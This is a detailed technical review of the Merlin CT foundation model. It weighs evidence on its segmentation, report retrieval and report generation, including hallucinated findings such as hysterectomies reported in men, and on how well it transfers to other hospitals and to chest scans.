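Merlin has an encoder but no decoder. Its last layer describes the scan at positions about 5 cm apart, which is far too coarse to trace a gallbladder. Blankemeier and colleagues therefore added a U-Net decoder with skip connections. Each block doubles the resolution, joins the result to the matching output of Merlin's encoder and applies two convolutions. The decoder had no pretraining and learned only from the labelled scans.

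The team trained every network inside the nnU-Net framework, with the same preprocessing, random changes to the training images and 1,000 rounds of training. This removes many accidental differences between the models, but gives nnU-Net a small advantage because its developers chose those settings for their own networks.

The team selected 401 scans of the chest, abdomen or pelvis from the TotalSegmentator dataset. It used 293 for training, 74 for validation and the 34 from the official test set for testing. To simulate a shortage of labels, it also trained the networks on a random tenth of the training scans.

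### With 29 scans and with 293

With a tenth of the scans, Merlin had the higher Dice score on 12 of the 20 structures. That is weak evidence by itself, because if the models were equally good and each structure were a coin toss, Merlin would still lead on 12 or more about a quarter of the time.

Merlin's largest gain over nnU-Net was on the prostate, where its Dice score was 41% higher. No other structure improved by more than 10%. If nnU-Net had scored 0.80 on average and 0.50 on the prostate, Merlin's 4.7% average lead would be 0.038, and the prostate would contribute 0.010 of that, or about a quarter.

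The prostate is also where one would expect pretraining to help. Women don't have one, and a chest scan doesn't reach it, so probably only a minority of the 29 training scans showed it. nnU-Net had to learn to outline the prostate from those few scans, while Merlin had already trained on thousands of reports with a section on the pelvic organs. Few of the 34 test scans can have shown a prostate either, so the 41% is a rough figure.

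With all 293 scans, the advantage disappeared. The team also trained Merlin's network from random weights and from weights learned on everyday photographs. Merlin's weights gave the best results, but the differences were only around 0.01. The transformer-based Swin UNETR scored 6.3% lower than the convolutional networks. So with enough labels, the choice of network mattered more than its starting weights.

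Pretraining may not account for all of the 4.7% difference between Merlin and nnU-Net with 29 scans, because the models differ in design as well as starting weights.

Blankemeier and colleagues give two reasons why nnU-Net does better when both models are trained on all the scans. Merlin's 152-layer network, which suits classification, may overfit more than nnU-Net's shallower one, and nnU-Net's settings were tuned for segmentation. The second reason is more convincing. Overfitting should be worse with 29 scans than with 293, yet Merlin was ahead with 29, although pretraining may have compensated. The pancreas experiment supports the second reason by directly showing the value of fitting the design to the data.

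Merlin's early layers may also make its outlines less precise. They shrink each slice by a factor of four before the first of the main ResNet blocks, so a 1.5 mm pixel becomes a 6 mm one. The skip connections start from those blocks and can't restore all the lost detail. This matters more at the edge of a small organ than in the middle of a liver.

### What 34 test scans can settle

nnU-Net's lead of 0.006 is so small for a test on 34 scans that it's fair to call the result a tie. If the gap between the two models varies from scan to scan with a standard deviation of 0.03, the average gap has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.010, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Reducing that margin to 0.006 would take nearly 100 test scans.

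Merlin's lead with few labels exceeds that margin, but it may also depend on which scans were drawn for training. The paper mentions only one random draw, and a different 29 scans might have included more prostates. Harsy and colleagues used a better design, repeating their own experiments with few labels on three different draws.

The paper also shows example outlines of three slices from one patient, made by the networks trained on a tenth of the scans. nnU-Net made a mistake on all three slices and Merlin on two. Both models got the bladder wrong on the same slice. The examples show what the errors look like, but one patient is too few to tell which model is better.

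Needing fewer labels has little practical value for these 20 structures, because TotalSegmentator already outlines them. It would be more useful for a structure that no public tool covers, where a hospital might have only 30 labelled scans of its own.

### Do pretrained models beat nnU-Net?

Harsy and colleagues have since run a much larger test, comparing nnU-Net with Merlin and six other pretrained models on 34 segmentation datasets. They used half of each dataset for training and half for testing. They gave the pretrained networks new decoders where necessary and chose a learning rate for each one.

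None of the seven models beat nnU-Net on average. nnU-Net's mean Dice score was 0.696 (95% interval 0.687–0.705), compared with 0.680 (0.671–0.688) for Merlin. CT-FM, which was trained on 148,000 CT scans, came closest with 0.685. Several of these models had looked competitive in their developers' own, narrower tests.

The average is a little unfair to Merlin, because 19 of the 34 datasets consist of MRI scans, which Merlin never saw in training. Its results on abdominal CT are more relevant:

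| What the dataset labels | Training scans (about) | nnU-Net | Merlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spleen | 20 | 0.967 | 0.973 |
| Abdominal organs | 60 | 0.831 | 0.852 |
| Liver and its tumours | 65 | 0.812 | 0.805 |
| Liver cancer, a second dataset | 32 | 0.809 | 0.750 |
| Liver vessels and tumours | 150 | 0.669 | 0.634 |
| Pancreas and its tumours | 140 | 0.637 | 0.563 |
| Colon cancer | 63 | 0.378 | 0.196 |

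Merlin scored higher than nnU-Net on both datasets of healthy organs and lower on all five that involve disease. The 95% intervals overlap on every dataset except those for the pancreas and colon, where nnU-Net was clearly better. On colon cancer, nnU-Net's score was almost twice Merlin's.

Merlin's two leads don't show that pretraining helped, either. Harsy and colleagues also trained ResEnc-L, another configuration of nnU-Net, from random weights, and it matched or beat Merlin on both the spleen (0.973) and the abdominal organs (0.857). The default nnU-Net is therefore not the strongest rival, and the Merlin paper's comparison with it may make Merlin look slightly better than a comparison with ResEnc-L would.

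The weak tumour results matter because labels are most likely to be scarce for tumours. Everyone has a liver, so organ outlines are comparatively easy to collect, but labelled colon cancers are scarce. Merlin's advantage with 29 scans was in outlining healthy anatomy and may not carry over to tumours, since it did worse than the dedicated tool with 32 training scans of liver cancer.

There are two reasons for caution about this test. The group converted all scans to nnU-Net's preferred voxel size and rescaled their intensities differently than in Merlin's original training, which may have made Merlin's weights less useful. The group also developed both nnU-Net and the new pretrained model that ranked first, so it has a stake in the outcome.

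That model, the convolutional version of nnFoundation, averaged 0.715. The same network trained from random weights averaged 0.704, so pretraining can raise the score even when there are plenty of labels, though here only by about 0.01. The pretraining used 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET scans, about 140 times as many scans as Merlin's training set.

As in the Merlin study, pretraining helped more when there were few labels. With only 10 training scans, it raised nnFoundation's score by an average of 3 points across six datasets. It also saved time, since the model reached 99% of its final performance with 15% of the usual fine-tuning.

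The kind of pretraining probably matters as well as the amount. nnFoundation learned by masked autoencoding, in which a network learns to fill in a scan that has been mostly hidden. To do that, it has to represent the location and shape of structures. Merlin learned to match whole scans to reports, which can often be done without knowing exactly where an organ ends. Blankemeier and colleagues suggest that masked autoencoding may help with segmentation but keep geometric detail that interferes with classification. Consistent with this, the nnFoundation pretraining that improved the convolutional network's outlines lowered its average AUROC on eight classification datasets from 0.729 to 0.681.

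Merlin's pretraining made almost no difference, on average, to its accuracy on unfamiliar scans in tests by Harsy and colleagues. They ran seven experiments, mostly on MRI, training models on one dataset and testing them on another with different scanners or patients. Merlin's average Dice score was 0.705, compared with 0.704 for a network trained from random weights and 0.749 for nnFoundation.

Another way to build a general segmentation model is to train it on outlines from many datasets. *Language-Guided Segmentation of Medical Images* describes SAT, a model that learned from more than 70 datasets and outlines whatever structure a user names in text. The review reports that SAT matches networks built for single tasks. SAT needs a great many expert outlines, but the work of drawing them is spread across many tasks.

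### When text questions replace outlines

An outline is often only the first step towards a medical decision. *INFORM-CT* (Tankel, Mazor and colleagues, 2026) tested how replacing segmentation tools with Merlin affects that decision. The paper's system, developed mainly at GE Healthcare, handles incidental findings, which are abnormalities found on a scan done for another reason. Most are harmless, and doctors use guidelines to decide which ones need follow-up.

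One language model turns the guideline into a decision tree, and a second writes a program that follows the tree. The program calls TotalSegmentator and other nnU-Net models to outline organs and masses, then measures each mass's size and brightness. For questions that are hard to express as a measurement, such as whether a mass looks suspicious, the program uses Merlin to compare the whole scan with a set of text labels.

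On 168 liver scans, the full system chose the correct recommendation 63.1% of the time. Replacing its segmentation steps with text questions to Merlin lowered accuracy to 20.5%, compared with 10% for choosing at random.

The liver guideline shows why this fails. For a low-risk patient, a mass of up to 1 cm needs no follow-up, while a slightly larger one requires a closer look at its features. A program can measure the difference between 0.9 and 1.1 cm on an outline. Merlin would have to detect that difference from a single embedding of the whole abdomen. The reports it was trained on may give sizes, but its training never required it to measure anything.

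The size of the drop is less certain than it looks. The reported accuracy of 20.45% is impossible with 168 scans, since 34 correct answers would give 20.24% and 35 would give 20.83%, so the group probably tested the reduced system on a different number of scans. The group also chose types of scan on which existing segmentation models could detect the masses, which favours the full system. The "correct" recommendations came from a language model that read the radiologists' reports, not from doctors who reviewed each case.

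Tankel and colleagues used Merlin without a decoder, so their experiment doesn't contradict Merlin's good organ outlines. It shows that matching a scan to text is a poor substitute for measuring the scan. Good outlines didn't always prevent errors, either. In one case, the system correctly outlined three liver masses, of about 2.0, 0.7 and 0.4 cm, but labelled harmless features as suspicious and recommended an unnecessary follow-up scan.

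## How well does Merlin match and write radiology reports?

Merlin is much better at matching scans to reports than at writing reports. Given a Stanford scan and 64 findings sections, it ranks the right section first 69.6% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing. But *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), a test of 13 CT models, found that Merlin's reports contain more clinically significant errors than a fixed text that describes every organ as normal.

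### Finding one report among 64

Blankemeier and colleagues divided Stanford's test scans into about 80 separate pools of 64. They repeated the test with pools of 32 and 128, and with impressions, the short summaries that Merlin never saw in training. The table shows how often Merlin ranked the right text first.

| Pool size | Guessing | OpenCLIP, findings | BiomedCLIP, findings | Merlin, findings | Merlin, impressions |
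|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.1% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 78.0% | 35.2% |
| 64 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 69.6% | 25.3% |
| 128 | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 17.4% |

Given a pool of 64 findings sections, Merlin ranks the right one in its top eight for 96.8% of scans, compared with 12.5% by chance. It matches reports to scans about equally well (68.7% for findings and 27.7% for impressions).

Findings sections are long, so Merlin might have learned to match them by something other than their medical content. The team tested impressions partly to rule out this shortcut. Merlin scored 25.3% on impressions, 16 times the rate of guessing, so at least some of what it learned carries over to a different kind of text. Impressions contain less information than findings, so the drop from 69.6% on findings isn't in itself evidence of a shortcut. If several impressions in a pool say roughly "nothing acute",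 no model can reliably match them to the right scans.

OpenCLIP and BiomedCLIP barely beat guessing, partly because they accept only short texts (77 and 256 tokens). OpenCLIP receives only about the first fifth of a typical findings section, which covers the bottom of the lungs and perhaps the liver, so it can't distinguish two patients whose reports differ only in the kidneys.

The token limit is probably not the main problem, though. Impressions are shorter, and the two models did no better on them (1.6% and 1.7%). The lifted models, which use every slice, also did only slightly better than guessing. The best of these, BiomedCLIP, beat ResnetCLIP, which has Merlin's text encoder and accepts 4,096 tokens. BiomedCLIP was trained with 16 scans per batch and ResnetCLIP with 2, so the number of wrong reports each scan is compared with in training may matter more here than the limit on text length.

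Merlin's recall falls slowly as the pool of reports grows. With 1,024 reports to choose from, it still ranks the right one first more than 30% of the time, about 300 times as often as random guessing would.

These figures are impressive, but a model can score well on this test without detecting much disease. The description of the pelvic organs reveals the patient's sex, and the report notes if the gallbladder is missing. If half the patients in a pool of 64 are women and one in six has no gallbladder, those two facts narrow the possible reports for a woman without a gallbladder to about five. Signs of old surgery, other missing organs and large cysts also help to identify a patient, whether or not they matter to the doctor.

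Merlin's recall dropped on 7,000 scans from an outside hospital. Blankemeier and colleagues point out that hospitals structure and word their reports differently, and that Merlin still did five to seven times better than the other models. Its lead was larger at Stanford, where it did 33 times better than BiomedCLIP on findings and 15 times better on impressions. If the other models stayed near chance at the outside hospital, a factor of five to seven would put Merlin's recall there at very roughly 8% to 15%.

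Hospitals rarely need to match a scan to its own report, because their records already link the two. Blankemeier and colleagues propose using Merlin to find earlier patients with similar scans, so that doctors can compare cases. The matching test doesn't measure how well Merlin does this. If Merlin's first choice is the report of another patient with the same kind of tumour, the test counts it as a failure, although a doctor might find that report useful.

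### Turning a scan into sentences

Merlin can't produce text by itself, so the team connected its image encoder to a language model. An adapter, a single layer of weights, converts the 2,048 numbers at each of the encoder's 490 grid positions into 4,096, the number the language model uses to represent a word. The language model receives the scan as 490 "words", followed by an instruction to write the report section for one organ system, such as the spleen. The program repeats this for each organ system and joins the sections into a report.

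The language model is RadLlama-7B, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. It had already trained on radiology reports and clinical notes from MIMIC, a public hospital database. The Merlin team trained the adapter from scratch and adjusted the language model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights W alone and adds a correction made of two much smaller matrices:

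W′ = W + B × A

A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix W contains 16.8 million numbers. If B has 100 columns and A has 100 rows, together they contain about 820,000 numbers, or 5% as many. Training only these small matrices takes far less memory than training W. For Merlin, the trained part was 5% of the language model's parameters.

Merlin writes a report one section at a time. The instruction for each section names the organ system but doesn't include the sections already written, so nothing in the method prevents one section from contradicting another.

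### What the text scores reward

The team compared Merlin's reports with RadFM's using four scores, each from 0 to 1, that measure similarity to the radiologist's report. The figures are for full findings sections.

| Score | What it rewards | RadFM | Merlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Short runs of words that also occur in the radiologist's report | 0.000 | 0.102 |
| ROUGE-2 | Shared pairs of neighbouring words | 0.011 | 0.262 |
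| BERTScore | Words with similar meanings in context | 0.224 | 0.588 |
| RadGraph-F1 | The same findings, with the same details such as place and severity | 0.008 | 0.293 |

The first two can give a high score to a dangerous mistake and a low score to a harmless rewording. Suppose the radiologist wrote "there is a small left pleural effusion". A program that writes "there is a small right pleural effusion" gets four of the six word pairs right, for a ROUGE-2 of 0.67, even though it puts the fluid on the wrong side. "Fluid around the left lung, small in amount" is correct but scores 0.

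Yuan, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this on Stanford's reports in *CT-FineBench*. They had a language model reword each report without changing the facts, and make a second version with almost the same words but wrong details, such as a changed location or size. On a scale of 100, the wrong versions scored 60.5 on BLEU and the accurate ones 29.8. The wrong versions also scored higher on BERTScore (93.3 against 88.2) and RadGraph-F1 (63.4 against 53.3).

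Stanford's reporting template also inflates the scores. Merlin's RadGraph-F1 is 0.879 for the adrenal glands and 0.805 for the spleen, both of which radiologists usually describe as normal, but only 0.167 for the digestive tract, where there is more to describe. Corbière and colleagues gave every patient the same report, built from the most common normal sentences in Stanford's training reports. On ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order, this report scored 0.268 and Merlin's reports scored 0.284.

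The comparison with RadFM mainly shows that Merlin has learned to write like Stanford's radiologists. Corbière and colleagues confirm that only Merlin had trained on Stanford reports. A fair test would have tuned both models on them.

The supplement gives the same pair of figures, 0.293 and 0.008, for the musculoskeletal section, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. The wide gap is real, because Yuan and colleagues also found one on full reports, where Merlin had a RadGraph score of 18.7 out of 100 and RadFM had 2.2.

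### Three reports next to the radiologist's

The Merlin paper includes three examples in which the team marked each phrase as correct, partly wrong, invented or missing. In one, Merlin correctly reports that the lining of the womb is thickened but leaves out the patient's gallstones, which are visible on the scan and mentioned in the radiologist's report.

Another example is the patient with a recent Whipple procedure whose pancreas the radiologist mistakenly listed as normal. Merlin describes the surgery in the right place, so its report is better than the radiologist's on this point. But it mentions fluid around only the right lung, when there is fluid around both. It also calls loose fluid near the surgical site a "collection", which would mean the fluid is walled off.

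The team's comments on this example omit two larger errors. The radiologist describes an 8.5 cm long pool of what looks like blood near the right kidney, which is missing from Merlin's report. Merlin's report also lists the uterus and ovaries as "surgically absent", although the radiologist describes a fibroid growing from the uterus.

The remaining Merlin report contradicts itself. It describes the gallbladder as surgically removed, then as normal. One section lists a 1 cm cyst in the left kidney, and another describes the kidneys as normal. The pelvis section describes the liver, gallbladder and spleen, and ends partway through a sentence about the pancreas. At 274 words, the report is longer than the radiologist's 154, yet it omits a widened ureter and a thickened bladder wall.

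Merlin also cites "series 3 image 207" for the invented cyst. This reference can't have come from the scan, because Merlin's input has only 160 slices and no series numbers. Radiologists include such references so colleagues can check a finding, and Merlin has learned to imitate the format. This makes an invented finding look better supported than it is.

Blankemeier and colleagues call Merlin's report writer an early demonstration with room for improvement. They conclude that it tends to under-report positive findings, but that when it does report one, that finding or a related one is usually present. Three examples are too few to test either claim.

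### More errors than a normal template

Corbière and colleagues, mostly at the Paris company Raidium, tested Merlin on all 5,125 scans in the released Stanford test set. Their program, RadMatch, uses a language model to split Merlin's report and the radiologist's report into single findings. It then pairs the findings that describe the same thing and grades the differences. A significant error is a missed, wrong or invented finding important enough to need follow-up or more urgent action.

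The most useful comparison is with the fixed normal report, because radiologists often start from such a template and edit it. An AI draft saves them corrections only if it contains fewer errors than the template.

| Report writer | Findings missed or wrong | Unsupported claims | Significant errors per report | Significant findings conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal template | 5.34 | 0.00 | 5.34 | 1.0% |
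| nnFoundationViT | 4.07 | 1.31 | 5.38 | 24.5% |
| Jolia | 4.79 | 0.97 | 5.76 | 11.3% |
| NV-Reason-CT | 4.90 | 0.90 | 5.80 | 9.2% |
| Merlin | 4.98 | 1.52 | 6.50 | 7.8% |
| RadFM | 5.38 | 1.53 | 6.90 | 0.4% |

Merlin ranks fifth of the ten models the group tested on these scans. It conveys about one in 13 of the significant findings, which confirms that it under-reports. But it also makes many false claims, which contradicts the more reassuring half of the developers' conclusion. Only 19.6% of its significant claims match the radiologist's report without a major error.

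Merlin's reports average 0.36 fewer missed or wrong findings than the template, but 1.52 more unsupported claims. Merlin would match the template overall only if an unsupported claim counted less than a quarter as much as a missed or wrong finding.

Most of the unsupported claims are that the uterus has been removed, which appears in 84% of Merlin's reports. The figure is 86% for patients known to be men because their radiologist described a prostate. Since the rate hardly depends on the patient's sex, the claim can't depend much on the scan. The "surgically absent" uterus in the Merlin team's example was probably the same error.

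False statements about removed organs make up more than 90% of Merlin's unsupported significant claims. Without them, Merlin would make about 5.1 significant errors per report, slightly fewer than the template. A developer might be able to prevent many of these statements fairly easily, for example by checking the patient's sex and surgical history in the hospital record, but this wouldn't help with the findings that Merlin misses.

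Merlin's advantage over RadFM is smaller on scans from outside Stanford. On 399 abdominal scans from another public dataset, AMOS-MM, which neither model trained on, Merlin makes 3.76 significant errors per report, RadFM makes 3.92, and the template makes 2.41. Merlin's reports convey only 1.5% of the significant findings in these scans.

No model beat the template on abdominal scans, and only two did on chest scans, so Merlin isn't unusual in losing to it. But although Merlin was trained on Stanford's reports, it made more errors on them than the public version of NV-Reason-CT, which was not. NV-Reason-CT also has a version adapted to Stanford's reports, but Corbière and colleagues did not test it.

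RadMatch's counts are probably too high, because it labels errors significant too readily. When radiologists reviewed its decisions on 60 studies, they agreed that 93.6% of the errors it counted were errors. On abdominal CT, however, they agreed with only 43 of its 61 "significant" labels. RadMatch also counts a correct claim as unsupported if the radiologist left that finding out of the report. Neither problem explains why some generated reports describe hysterectomies in men.

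Merlin did better on a narrower test by Yuan and colleagues, who turned the details in 5,082 Stanford reports, such as a lesion's location or size, into 20,120 questions. A language model then looked for the answers in the generated reports. A correct answer earned 1 point, a partly correct one 0.5, and a wrong or missing one 0. Merlin scored 22.4 out of 100, compared with 4.8 for Hulu-Med, a general medical model, and 1.0 for RadFM.

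Invented findings, such as Merlin's false reports of hysterectomies, don't lower this score because the questions cover only findings that the radiologist reported. The questions are also limited to the 30 findings labelled in the Stanford dataset, many of them conspicuous. This may be one reason Merlin does better on them than its 7.8% in the RadMatch test would suggest.

### Tuning Merlin on Egyptian reports

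A hospital would probably tune Merlin's report writer on its own reports before using it. Elbakry, Sheha and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *A Multi-Center Benchmark for Abdominal Disease Diagnosis and Report Generation*, using scans from 1,254 patients at two Egyptian centres. They tuned four report writers on data from 760 patients at one centre, then tested them on 219 other patients from that centre and 169 from the second.

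The task is harder than the one Merlin was built for. Merlin's dataset contains almost no scans taken without contrast dye. The models receive only such scans, but the radiologists who wrote the reference reports also had scans taken with the dye. If scans without dye were enough, patients with poor kidney function or an allergy to the dye could avoid it.

Elbakry and colleagues' main score is GREEN. A language model counts the findings that two reports share and the clinically significant errors, and the score is the first count divided by the sum of both, here multiplied by 100.

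| Model | Built for | Second centre, before tuning | First centre, after tuning | Second centre, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT2Rep | Chest CT | not tested | 65.0 | 40.5 |
| BTB3D | Chest CT | not tested | 36.7 | 29.1 |
| Merlin | Abdominal CT | 5.0 | 35.0 | 26.6 |
| M3D | Many kinds of scan | 1.3 | 35.6 | 24.2 |

Before tuning, Merlin's reports were nearly useless at both centres, with a score of 6.3 at the first. Tuning raised its score more than fivefold. But M3D, a general model like RadFM, improved even more, finishing level with Merlin at the first centre and slightly behind at the second. This suggests that much of Merlin's lead over RadFM at Stanford came from tuning, and that RadFM could have closed much of it with the same training.

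Training on abdominal scans gave Merlin no clear advantage, since both chest models, BTB3D and CT2Rep, scored higher at each centre. With 169 patients and no published confidence intervals, BTB3D's small lead could be due to chance. CT2Rep's lead is much larger, but some of it may come from learning the first centre's phrasing, because its ROUGE-L fell from 49.3 there to 25.0 at the second centre.

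GREEN is an unreliable measure for abdominal reports, so small differences in the table mean little. Yuan and colleagues found that Merlin's generated reports scored 30.2 on GREEN, while accurate rewordings of the radiologists' reports scored only 17.6. When two experts rated 100 of Merlin's reports, GREEN's correlation with their ratings was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement. None of the seven automatic scores in that comparison had a correlation above 0.37.

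Elbakry and colleagues also present a generated report that correctly describes the portal vein, which carries blood from the gut to the liver, as free of clots. They take this as a sign that the model can recover information normally seen only with contrast. This is weak evidence because most patients have no such clot, so a model that wrote the same sentence in every report would usually be right.

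Merlin did better at diagnosis in the same study. With classifiers for 53 diseases, it averaged an AUROC of 0.691 on contrast-free scans at the first centre and 0.631 at the second, marginally ahead of Pillar-0 and further ahead of M3D. On contrast scans, it scored 0.765 and 0.686. Measured from 0.5, the score expected from guessing, contrast-free scans retain about 72% of the diagnostic power at the first centre and 70% at the second. Elbakry and colleagues put the figure at 90%, but they measure from zero.

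Merlin therefore had the best average for diagnosis but not for writing, even though both tasks use the same image encoder. Its weaker writing may be largely due to the adapter and language model, which Blankemeier and colleagues say they have not yet optimised. A hospital that wants draft reports from Merlin might do better to replace those parts than to retrain the encoder.

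## Does Merlin work in other hospitals and on chest scans?

Merlin detects findings on scans from other hospitals, but less reliably than at Stanford. Its average F1 was 0.647 at a site in another state, compared with 0.741 on Stanford's test scans. Its image encoder is also useful for chest scans, at least after someone trains a classifier on labelled ones.

### Why a model can fail at another hospital

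Merlin's Stanford test scans come from the same hospital, scanners and years as its training scans. Another hospital can differ in its equipment, its patients and how its radiologists write reports. Researchers call this kind of difference between training and later data a distribution shift.

A shift in slice thickness changes how much detail a scan records, because each voxel records the average density across the thickness of its slice. Suppose a 2 mm tall kidney stone measures 600 Hounsfield units and the tissue around it measures 40. A 2 mm slice that lines up exactly with the stone shows it at 600, but a 5 mm slice mixes it with 3 mm of tissue and shows it at 264. Merlin's preprocessing converts every scan to 3 mm slices, but it can't restore detail that the original scan lacks.

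Scanner settings also affect the image. Tube voltage sets the energy of the X-rays. Contrast dye looks brighter at lower voltages, so the same liver has different brightness values at 100 and 140 kilovolts (kV). A lower tube current means fewer X-rays and a grainier image. Manufacturers also use different software to turn X-ray signals into images, which affects sharpness and noise.

Patients differ as well. Older people have more calcified arteries and thinner bones, so even their "negative" scans look less like a young person's.

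A model can also learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations* (Wu, Witschey and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from X-ray research. In one, pneumonia classifiers could identify an image's hospital more than 99.9% of the time. If one hospital has more pneumonia than another, a model can score well by telling the hospitals apart, but this won't help it at a third hospital. In the other, a hip-fracture classifier's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.52, barely better than guessing, when researchers compared patients with similar backgrounds and hospital care.

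### The three outside sites

Blankemeier and colleagues tested Merlin on 37,855 abdominal scans from three other sites, two of them in California. Co-authors ran Merlin on the scans from sites 1 and 3, so these tests used outside data but were not run by outside groups.

| | Stanford test set | Site 1 (another state) | Site 2 (California) | Site 3 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal scans | 5,137 | 6,997 | 25,986 | 4,872 |
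| Average age | 54.5 | 62.3 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Slices thicker than 3 mm | under 0.1% | 98% | 0.2% | 6% |
| Main scanner makers | GE 61%, Siemens 39% | GE over 99% | Canon 96% | GE 92% |
| Main tube voltages | 120 kV 57%, 100 kV 38% | 120 kV 60%, 140 kV 31% | 120 kV 95% | 120 kV 92% |
| Average tube current (mA) | 440 | 161 | 220 | 329 |

Site 1's scans differ most from Stanford's. Nearly all of them have slices thicker than 3 mm, while only 18 of the roughly 20,000 scans in Merlin's training and validation sets do. The team attributes Merlin's lower score there to the thick slices and the radiologists' reporting style. But site 1 also used 140 kV far more often than Stanford and, on average, about a third of Stanford's tube current. The thick slices partly make up for the low current, because averaging over more tissue reduces noise.

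At site 2, the main change is the scanner. Merlin's training data contains no Canon scans.

Site 3 is the mildest test of the three. The team points to its GE scanners and almost uniform use of 120 kV, but GE scanners and 120 kV each account for more than half of Merlin's training scans. Site 3 therefore covers a narrower range of scanning conditions, all familiar from training, in somewhat older patients. Tube voltage can't explain any difference between sites 2 and 3, because both use 120 kV for more than 90% of their scans.

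### Merlin's lead over its rivals

The team gave Merlin the same text prompts as at Stanford, with no further training. The next-best model at every site was a "lifted" model, which processes slices separately and then merges them.

| Test scans | Next-best model | Merlin's lead in F1, relative to that model |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | OpenCLIP | 17.2% |
| Site 1 | BiomedCLIP | 34.4% |
| Site 2 | ResnetCLIP | 15.7% |
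| Site 3 | ResnetCLIP | 8.9% |

The team had tuned all these competing models on Stanford's data, so the test compares ways of building a model and doesn't show how Merlin would perform against tools that hospitals already use.

Merlin's lead is largest at site 1 because the other models' F1 fell by 25.5% there from its level at Stanford, while Merlin's fell by about 13%. Merlin's F1 was 34.4% higher than BiomedCLIP's, which implies that BiomedCLIP scored about 0.48, or 0.17 less than Merlin.

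Blankemeier and colleagues report that every rival did worse than chance at site 1. BiomedCLIP's 0.48 is just below the 0.5 that a coin flip would score on a balanced set, although a badly placed threshold could also explain it. If the team balanced site 1's scans as it did Stanford's, Merlin's 0.647 is also slightly below the 0.667 that a program would score by always answering yes. Merlin's 95% interval, 0.607 to 0.678, includes 0.667.

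The team attributes Merlin's advantage to its 3D image encoder, arguing that all the models had the same training and text encoder. But only ResnetCLIP shares Merlin's text encoder, and the lifted models had much shorter training.

Merlin's lead at site 3 is only about half as large as at Stanford, although site 3's scans are the most similar to Stanford's. A lead can shrink because Merlin did worse or because the models it is compared with did better, so it is a poor measure of how well Merlin works at a new hospital.

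Each site differs from Stanford in several ways at once, so it is impossible to tell how much each difference matters. The team could easily test the effect of slice thickness by averaging Stanford's thin slices into 5 mm ones, running Merlin again and measuring how far its score falls. Merlin's weak results at site 1 on free air and appendicitis, which are detected from small details, suggest that thickness plays a part.

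### How the labels could distort the scores

At sites 1 and 2, the team labelled scans by searching the radiologists' reports for the phrases it had used at Stanford. At site 3, it used a language model, Qwen3-30B, to extract the abdominal findings from the reports. The paper describes a manual review of the Stanford labels but none of the labels from the outside sites.

Stanford's radiologists describe normal organs with a shared template, whereas those at site 1 use their own words. Blankemeier and colleagues think this probably explains Merlin's lower score at site 1. But in this test Merlin receives only the scan and the prompts, not the hospital's report, so reporting style can affect the score only through the labels.

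A phrase search can miss a finding that a radiologist describes in words the search doesn't include, or count "ascites has resolved" as ascites. Wu and colleagues labelled scans with a similar but more elaborate search, and their results give an idea of the error rate. They tuned the chest version to match an existing set of machine-made labels, and it still missed 14% of the positive labels.

Suppose a detector correctly classifies 74.1% of both positive and negative scans, for an F1 of 0.741. If 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, its measured F1 falls to 0.69, about halfway to Merlin's score at site 1. Label errors would have to affect about one scan in five to explain the whole drop.

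The phrase search may also have left few usable scans. Merlin's confidence interval is 2.5 times as wide at site 1 as at Stanford, although site 1 supplied more scans. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so this difference is consistent with site 1 having about a sixth as many usable examples. The remaining scans would be those whose reports use Stanford's phrases, and they may not be typical of the site.

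A language model handles varied wording better, but it can misread a sentence or infer a finding that the radiologist didn't report. The change of method also makes site 3's scores hard to compare with those from the other sites. These problems also affect the models compared with Merlin, so they cast more doubt on Merlin's absolute scores than on its lead.

### An independent test in Pennsylvania

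Wu and colleagues, mostly at the University of Pennsylvania, ran the released Merlin model on 14,290 abdominal scans from their own hospital system, each from a different patient. Merlin's average AUROC across 30 findings was 0.656, compared with 0.72 when Dahal and colleagues tested it on Stanford's scans. Its margin over 0.5, the score for guessing, was nearly 30% smaller in Wu's test, though the two groups used different labels and may have worded their prompts differently.

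The Pennsylvania group's model, ACT, averaged 0.683 and did better than all the other models on 18 of the 30 findings. Merlin was better than ACT at detecting an enlarged spleen, an enlarged liver and fatty liver, but it was weak at detecting emergencies. ACT's AUROC for bowel obstruction was 0.85, 0.27 above the best of the five other models in the test, so Merlin can have scored no more than 0.58. By the same reasoning, Merlin scored 0.65 or less for free air.

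ACT encodes each slice separately and then merges the results, much as the lifted models do. Its lead shows that a model without a 3D encoder can transfer to a new hospital at least as well as Merlin. The lead doesn't prove that ACT's design is better, because ACT was trained on all of Merlin's released scans and more than 47,000 chest scans.

### The chest experiment

For the chest test, Blankemeier and colleagues used 63,711 scans from site 3, with 57,468 for training and 6,243 for testing. They froze Merlin's image encoder and trained linear probes on its embeddings to detect 24 conditions, using labels that Qwen extracted from the reports. They trained and tested probes for three other foundation models in the same way. Merlin's average AUROC was 24.7% higher than CT-CLIP's, 14.0% higher than M3FM's and about equal to CT-FM's.

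The three models had different purposes:

- **CT-CLIP** detects multiple abnormalities in chest scans and retrieves similar cases. Its developers trained it on scans from CT-RATE, a public dataset. According to *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography*, CT-RATE contains 25,692 chest scans from 21,304 patients, all taken without contrast dye.
- **M3FM** is a model for lung cancer screening, which normally uses low-dose scans without dye.
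- **CT-FM** is a general CT model. *Vision Foundation Models for Computed Tomography* (2025) describes how its developers trained it without reports on 148,000 scans from collections covering different types of cancer. They then adapted it to outline structures throughout the body, outline tumours and flag abnormal head scans.

The 24 conditions include pulmonary embolism and aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the aorta), which doctors usually need contrast dye to see. CT-CLIP and M3FM were therefore at a disadvantage on these two conditions, whereas nearly all of Merlin's training scans show the effects of dye.

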